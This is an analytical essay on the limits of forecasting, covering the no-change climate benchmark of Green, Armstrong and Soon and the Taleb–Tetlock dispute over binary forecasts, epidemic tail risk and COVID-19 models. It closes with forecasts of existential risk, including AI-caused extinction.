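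Makridakis, Hogarth and Gaba described a dilemma for managers, according to Makridakis and Taleb. Managers who accept the limits of forecasting cannot tell whether their decisions are right, and those who reject the limits suffer surprises. In their 2009 book *Dance with Chance*, the three proposed accepting uncertainty, estimating it from past data, and then increasing the estimate to allow for events that the data do not contain. The last step is the hardest because a record of calm years does not show how large the increase should be, so two sensible managers could choose very different increases for the same forecast.

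Makridakis and Taleb (2009) asked in their closing paper, *Living in a world of low levels of predictability*, why people resist the evidence that they forecast badly. They partly blamed an "illusion of control", and wanted decision-makers to give it up, limit the harm from surprises, and look for ways to profit from them. Gilliland applied this to business in his post for SAS. A firm that cannot forecast demand well enough can try to smooth demand, or redesign its supply chain to depend less on the forecast. That works when the firm controls the source of the problem, as it rarely does in a banking crisis or an epidemic.

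### "No change" as a climate forecast

In *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making* (2009), the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong and the astrophysicist Willie Soon applied the preference for simple methods to climate policy. They argued that a climate forecast should influence policy only if it is usefully more accurate than assuming that temperature will not change. They chose that benchmark because Antarctic ice cores show large, irregular temperature swings over 800,000 years and no obvious trend.

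Green, Armstrong and Soon took the British Met Office's global temperatures from 1850 to 2007 and used each year's figure as the forecast for each of the next hundred years, as far as the data allowed. The average error of the resulting 10,750 forecasts was 0.18 °C for 20 years ahead, 0.24 °C for 50 and less than 0.4 °C for 100. They thought these errors were so small that even a perfect forecast would be unlikely to help policymakers.

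They then tested a projection of 0.03 °C of warming a year, made in 1992 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. For each test they divided the projection's total error by the benchmark's, so a ratio below 1 means the IPCC's projection was more accurate than the benchmark.

| Period and method | Met Office data | Satellite data |
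| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992–2008, all forecasts made from 1991 | 0.98 | 1.82 |
| 1992–2008, new forecasts made from each year | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 1851–1975, all forecasts made from 1850 | 10.1 | – |
| 1851–1975, new forecasts made from each year | 7.67 | – |

Three of the four ratios for the years after the projection favour the IPCC, though 17 years is a short test. The very large ratios for 1851–1975 come from applying the IPCC's rate from 1850, which the IPCC never did. This implies 3.75 °C of warming by 1975, but the rate belonged to a scenario of rapidly growing emissions from the 1990s onwards, and people burned far less fuel before 1975 than that scenario assumed.

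Green and colleagues ended by forecasting that every remaining year of the century would be within 0.5 °C of 2008. Their own data gave weak support for this. Even at horizons below 65 years, some of the benchmark's forecasts (fewer than one in eight) had missed by more than 0.5 °C, while the new forecast required all of the roughly ninety remaining years to stay within that range.

The forecast that temperatures would stay within 0.5 °C of 2008 failed within fifteen years. In NASA's global record, 2023, 2024 and 2025 all exceeded that limit, and 2024 was about 0.7 °C warmer than 2008. The starting year was cool, and El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, raised temperatures in 2023 and 2024, but 2025 exceeded the limit without an El Niño. The no-change benchmark does even worse when the paper's first test is extended to 2025. NASA's record shows about 0.8 °C of warming since 1991. The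 IPCC's rate gives 1.02 °C, which is about 0.2 °C too high, while the benchmark gives no warming, which is about 0.8 °C too low.

Critics had objected well before these results. In reply to an earlier critique by Green and Armstrong, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt pointed out that IPCC projections had already done better than a no-change forecast (Gavin, 2007, *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*, on the blog RealClimate).

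Fildes and Kourentzes gave a more mixed reply in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 2011). They compared statistical methods with a leading climate model from the Met Office's Hadley Centre, at horizons of 10 and 20 years. The simple methods forecast global temperature at least as accurately as the model and captured trends it had missed. Fildes and Kourentzes therefore agreed that climate modellers should compare their forecasts with simple benchmarks, but they read their results as further evidence of warming and recommended combining the two approaches.

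In a published comment, the climate scientist Noel Keenlyside (2011) welcomed their paper and conceded that researchers had traditionally judged climate models by how well they reproduced the climate, not by how well they predicted it. Goldstein and Gigerenzer's temperature curves show why reproducing the climate is not enough, and Green and colleagues were right to press the point.

In their unpublished reply, *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change*, Green and Soon stressed that Fildes and Kourentzes's statistical methods projected average warming of only 0.007 °C a year. They concluded that predictions of dangerous warming were "not a proper basis for policy decisions". NASA's record since 1991 shows warming of a little over 0.02 °C a year, closer to the IPCC's figure of 0.03 than to 0.007.

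Climate models have also underestimated warming. Carbon Brief's *What does it mean when a climate model gets it right?* described a model that had forecast recent warming well and projected temperatures about 0.8 °C above the 1996 level by 2040. By NASA's figures, 2024 was already warmer than that, although a single hot year is not a fair test of a long-term forecast.

The 2009 paper mistakenly treated a naive benchmark as a prediction. Expecting no change requires a reason to believe that the future will resemble the past, and the ice-core record gave no such reason. Carbon dioxide stayed below about 300 parts per million throughout the 800,000-year record, but by 2008 it had reached about 385. Green and colleagues dismissed the belief that "things have changed" as common but invalid. They cited a bet in which the economist Julian Simon correctly predicted that five metals would not become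 more expensive in the 1980s, but metal prices are no evidence about greenhouse gases. The benchmark failed because it ignored a trend. Fat tails had little to do with it, since global temperature changes slowly from year to year.

Green and colleagues also measured errors in degrees, although policymakers care about damage. They acknowledged that they had not examined the costs or benefits of warming. Yet they wrote that anyone who had assumed constant temperatures "would have had no reason for regret", which nobody can know without examining those costs.

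Makridakis and Taleb added that accurate climate predictions were impossible, and that any action to protect the environment would need another justification. The first claim was too pessimistic, because the IPCC's crude straight line has stayed close to the record. The second doesn't settle which policy to choose. Green and colleagues treated doing nothing as the natural starting point because it is usually cheapest. But a homeowner who cannot predict a fire still buys insurance, because the possible loss is large compared with the premium. Taleb's own rule is to treat an unknown tail as fat, so uncertainty about the climate is a reason to pay for protection.

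## The dispute over forecasting catastrophes, 2013 to 2026

How much protection is worth buying depends on how large a loss might be, as well as on how likely it is. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, warned that decision-makers and researchers often confuse the two. The paper's opening, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, gives the example of the First World War. A few observers saw that the great powers might fight, but virtually nobody foresaw that the war would kill twenty million people. Philip Tetlock is a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give accurate probabilities for yes-or-no questions. Within ten years, he and Taleb were disagreeing in the *International Journal of Forecasting* about what their paper meant.

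### What a probability leaves out

Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argued that being good at binary forecasts does not make someone good at handling real losses. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, later expressed the gap as an identity. For losses above a threshold K,

tail loss = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, integrated from K upward

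Every loss beyond the threshold includes the first K units, which gives the first term. Each further unit adds the probability that the loss reaches it, and the integral sums these probabilities. A binary forecast at K supplies only the first term. For a power law with α above 1, the second term equals the first divided by α − 1, so it is the larger term when α is below 2.

| Tail | Second term as a multiple of the first |
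| --- | --- |
| Normal, threshold at six standard deviations | 0.03 |
| Power law, α = 3 | 0.5 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 1 |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | 5 |
| Power law, α = 1 or less | Infinite |

The probability and the tail loss can move in opposite directions. Suppose a region's annual chance of a flood falls from 10% to 5%, but the cost of a flood rises from 20 million to 60 million. A binary forecaster will correctly report that floods have become rarer, but the expected annual loss has risen from 2 million to 3 million.

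Taleb used the distinction to defend the public against psychologists, who had found that people overestimate the chance of dying from rare causes such as tornadoes. With α at 1.15, a value he used as an illustration, the tail loss is 7.7 times what it would be if every disaster only just reached the threshold. Someone who made that assumption would still underestimate the loss even if they overestimated the probability sevenfold. Overestimating a probability is therefore not the same as overestimating a risk. Whether people's fears are well judged remains unproven, because Taleb only conjectured that they had severity in mind when they answered the psychologists.

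Taleb also wrote that a good record on yes-or-no forecasts may be a "reverse indicator" of performance. That can be true of a fund that earns a little in most years by insuring others against a crash, and he and his co-authors noted in 2023 that the hedge funds with the best records had proved the most vulnerable in 2008. But such a fund gets its good record by accepting the risk of a rare, large loss. A forecaster who only states probabilities accepts no such risk, so the comparison is a poor reason to distrust accurate forecasters.

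### The COVID-19 exchange

In June 2020 the International Institute of Forecasters published two short essays on the pandemic, and the journal later ran longer versions. In one, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) argued that forecasting had failed. New York's governor had cited projections that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April it had 18,569 patients in hospital. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. Eight models' forecasts of American deaths in a single week, made only about three weeks ahead, ranged from 2,419 to 11,190.

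Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) pointed out that a forecast that makes people change their behaviour cannot be judged by what happens afterwards. Ioannidis and colleagues called it "slippery" to credit lockdowns with the whole difference between forecasts and outcomes. Their objection is reasonable, because that defence could excuse any overestimate.

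At least one of the examples in the journal version, *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), turned out to be a good forecast. In June, Ashish Jha of Harvard had warned that American deaths would pass 200,000 in September. The paper objected that daily deaths had dropped well below the level he had assumed, while noting that they had since risen. Johns Hopkins University's count passed 200,000 on 22 September.

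Later studies found that many forecasts failed, but not always by overstating the danger. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). The experts were more accurate but still substantially underestimated how large the pandemic would be by the end of the year. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (2022) rated the best American models "quite accurate", but 16 of the 22 individual models failed a test of whether outcomes matched their stated probabilities, mostly because they were overconfident. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (2024) found that about two-thirds of the models did worse than a benchmark that assumed no change in case numbers.

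Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo thought that the forecasters and their critics were both wrong, because a single number was the wrong thing to forecast. An epidemic grows by multiplication, so a small error in its growth rate becomes a large error in its size. Over 60 days, cases grow about a million-fold if they double every three days, but only about 33,000-fold if they double every four. They showed how this can produce a fat tail. If a growth exponent r exceeds y with probability e^(−λy), then e^r exceeds x with probability x^(−λ), which is a power law with tail exponent α = λ. Fairly mild uncertainty about r therefore produces extreme uncertainty about the number of deaths.

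Ioannidis and his co-authors replied that no serious modeller would summarise such a skewed distribution with one number, and they recommended forecasting the whole distribution. Both sides opposed relying on point forecasts, so the statistical disagreement was about how fat the tail was.

### An exponent from 72 epidemics

The estimate came from *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), which listed 72 epidemics since 429 BC that had each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million, which suggests that a few epidemics account for most of the deaths.

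An ordinary power law with α below 1 has an infinite mean, but an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale before they fitted the tail. They replaced each death toll Y with

Z = L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L))

where L is a small lower limit and H is the world's population, 7.7 billion. The change is negligible for any epidemic on record. The Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become about 138.7 million. But as Y approaches the whole population, Z goes to infinity, so an unbounded power law can describe Z without implying an impossible number of deaths.

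They then used extreme value theory to fit a curve to the 25 epidemics that had killed more than about 200,000 people. The fit gave a shape parameter of 1.62, so α, its reciprocal, was about 0.62. They converted the result back to real deaths, which cannot exceed the population. This limit made the mean for epidemics above the threshold finite but still very large, at 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record.

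Taleb had once dismissed extreme value theory, but in 2020 he and his co-authors called methods for measuring the tail "quite potent". The new transformation deals with the population limit but does not make α easier to estimate. The shape parameter has a standard error of 0.52, so a rough 95% range for α runs from 0.4 to 1.7. Cirillo and Taleb admitted in a footnote that more data might show a finite mean even without the limit. The evidence is good that the tail is very fat, but at best suggestive that α is below 1.

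To test the estimate, they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, repeating this 10,000 times, and also removed up to seven epidemics at a time. The shape parameter stayed above 1 throughout. With the altered death tolls, it varied by only about 0.10, a fifth of its standard error. Poor record-keeping therefore probably does not explain the result. The tests do little to address the larger problem, which is that the historical record contains only 25 large epidemics.

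Uncertainty about the shape parameter also affects the mean. In Cirillo and Taleb's formula, moving the parameter one standard error down or up changes the mean from 20 million deaths to about 5 million or about 50 million, if the other fitted parameter stays the same. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo went too far when they wrote that variables with α of 1 or less are "simply not forecastable" because they have no mean. Epidemic deaths do have a mean, which Cirillo and Taleb had just estimated, but their estimate could be several times too high or too low.

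Ioannidis and his co-authors objected that the 72 epidemics were a badly biased sample, because the worst outbreaks were recorded and millions of small ones were not. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo answered that extreme value theory is designed to use only the extremes. They were right about the exponent, α, which stays the same when thousands of small outbreaks are added. But adding them lowers the power law's constant, C, which matters to anyone who has just detected a new disease. Of the 72 listed epidemics, 25, or about a third, killed more than 200,000 people. If there were really 2,500 outbreaks with over 1,000 deaths, those 25 would be only 1% of them.

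Ioannidis and his co-authors also noticed that the list contained no epidemic originating in sub-Saharan Africa before HIV, which the list dates from 1920. This objection is harder to answer, because removing epidemics at random does not simulate a historical record that omits most of a continent.

The two sides were closer on policy than their language suggested. Both favoured masks and acting early. Ioannidis and his co-authors accepted that extreme value theory may be useful before an outbreak and in its first stages, and that an immediate lockdown made sense while tens of millions of deaths were possible. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo described lockdowns as a result of the failure to quarantine travellers sooner, and warned that they could do lasting damage.

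The two sides disagreed about what to do once data arrived. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo held that the tail stays just as fat as people learn about a disease. That is true of epidemics as a class, but learning about one disease can rule out the worst outcomes. If a virus kills 1% of the people it infects, it can kill at most about 77 million of the world's 7.7 billion people, unless it mutates or hospitals collapse. Ioannidis and his co-authors also asked whether governments should prepare for an event with a 0.1% or 0.001% chance, and at what price, a question that an estimate of α does not answer.

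### Tetlock's defence

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo had also attacked Tetlock's work on forecasting tournaments, whose best performers are known as superforecasters. They called it a "masquerade" to use such contests to assess tail risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments were never meant for that. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, had sponsored them to improve analysts' answers to questions that events would soon settle, such as whether the Assad regime would collapse in 2013. The organisers chose questions about events that experts judged 10% to 90% likely, because nobody can show much skill on questions whose answers are nearly certain.

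On more than 400 such questions over four years, Tetlock's team had average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to secret information. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The team's results are strong evidence of skill on questions of that kind.

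Tetlock and his co-authors then separated accuracy from the decision to raise an alarm. A more accurate forecaster gives fewer false alarms for the same number of real threats detected, but a policymaker still has to decide how many false alarms are tolerable. They illustrated this with approximate curves for superforecasters and ordinary forecasters:

| Real threats detected | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters |
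| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Here a false alarm rate of 16% means that forecasters raise an alarm in 16% of cases with no threat. They saw Taleb's programme as an argument for moving down the table and their own as a way to improve every row, so the two could work together. But by these figures, better accuracy helps a very cautious policymaker very little. One who insists on catching 99% of threats gets an alarm nearly all the time from either group. The problem is worse when threats are rare. If one case in a thousand is a real threat, only about one in 320 of the superforecasters' alarms in the top row is correct.

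The best argument made by Tetlock and his co-authors was that precaution also requires probabilities. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo had accepted that some warnings are frivolous, and limited their advice to systemic risks that spread by multiplying. But people have described ways that genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could cause disaster. Someone has to decide which of these scenarios are too improbable to act on, and a policymaker who refuses to state a probability still relies on an unstated one. Tetlock and his co-authors asked what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%.

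Tetlock and his co-authors conceded that they expected the gains from their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knew where the gains would run out. Scoring is part of the difficulty. If an event has a true chance of one in 1,000, a forecaster who says one in 10,000 does worse on the Brier score than one who gives the true chance by less than a millionth of a point, on average. They suggested logarithmic scoring, which heavily penalises anyone who gives a tiny probability to something that then happens. But that penalty applies only after such an event happens, and a thousand independent questions, each with a one-in-1,000 chance, would produce no event 37% of the time.

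### The 2023 reply

Taleb, Richman and their co-authors answered with the identity and a new result about errors. Rearranging the power law gives the threshold that matches a given probability:

K = L × P^(−1/α)

where L is a constant. If α is 0.5, halving the probability multiplies the matching threshold by 2², or four. Suppose a health ministry wants enough capacity for all but the worst 1% of epidemics, and calculates that this means a million deaths. If the calculation really describes the worst 0.5%, the ministry is working from a point on the curve where the deaths are four times as high as at the 1% point. With α at 3, the same error would change the threshold by only 26%.

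The result matters to anyone who fixes a probability and then works out what to build, as Dutch engineers do when they design sea defences for a flood expected once in 10,000 years. In tournaments, question writers fix the threshold and forecasters estimate the probability. By the same formula, fat tails make these binary forecasts less sensitive to the exact threshold. At α = 0.5, setting the threshold four times too high only halves the correct probability.

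Taleb and his co-authors concluded that, if a binary bet cannot protect someone against the full loss, skill at predicting the probability gives "no information" about the tail loss. This contradicts their own mathematical identity, which includes the probability. If the chance of a pandemic rises from 1% to 10% and its likely severity stays the same, the tail loss rises tenfold. Their argument was stronger when they asked who would act differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea moved from 15% to 17%.

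The two sides also quarrelled about money. Tetlock and his co-authors challenged Taleb to disclose how his strategies for profiting from crashes had performed. Taleb's side replied that qualified investors could already see the returns, and that a single record proves nothing anyway. They then asked why people who forecast so well were not rich, though wealth is hardly a better test of forecasting skill than a trading record.

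The two sides disagreed about what the 2013 paper had said. Tetlock and his co-authors wrote that it had recognised the two approaches as complementary, while Taleb and his co-authors wrote that it said "the exact opposite". The paper's abstract supports Taleb's reading on the main issue. It warns that binary forecasts capture real exposures poorly, and that using binary bets to protect against open-ended losses "can be disastrous". But a forecast can contribute to a loss estimate even when it is an inadequate substitute for one. For example, the observers who expected a European war did not foresee its scale, but they were better prepared than people who expected peace.

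### Forecasting extinction

Tetlock and several colleagues had meanwhile begun testing forecasters on very rare events. In 2022 they recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, many of them specialists in the risks from AI, nuclear war, climate change or disease. The participants first forecast alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers. Since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, the organisers also asked them to predict one another's answers.

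| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, published in the journal in 2025, Ezra Karger and colleagues reported that four months of argument had hardly changed either side's forecasts, and that the groups' estimates of the risk of extinction still differed sixfold. The participants had only each other's arguments to go on, whereas in ordinary tournaments events eventually show who was right.

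The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked 38 of the near-term questions in 2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Both had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. This is some evidence that the experts understood AI better, but accuracy about a mathematics contest may not carry over to forecasts of extinction. In December 2026, Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that AI forecasters had nearly matched professionals on ordinary questions by that summer, though such questions do not test skill at forecasting rare events.

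The mathematical gap between a probability and a loss, which underlies Taleb's objection to binary forecasts, disappears for extinction. Extinction either happens or doesn't, and the loss is total but bounded. If the threshold in the identity is the death of everyone alive, no more people can die, so the second term is zero and the tail loss is the population multiplied by the probability. Someone who also counts the people who would never be born will use a larger number than the population, but that number is the same however humanity ends.

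The gap returns for catastrophes short of extinction, but it has a limit. An event that kills at least a tenth of humanity can at most kill everyone, which is ten times the threshold, so the tail loss is between one and ten times the threshold multiplied by the probability. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Uncertainty about the probability can therefore matter as much as uncertainty about the size.

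Another objection from Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo does apply to extinction. They compared weighing costs and benefits under such risks to weighing the costs and benefits of playing Russian roulette, where one bad result ends the game. But a person who refuses a one-in-six chance of death may still accept a one-in-a-million chance of death to drive across town. How much humanity should give up to avoid extinction also depends on the odds, and no forecaster has a record of estimating them.
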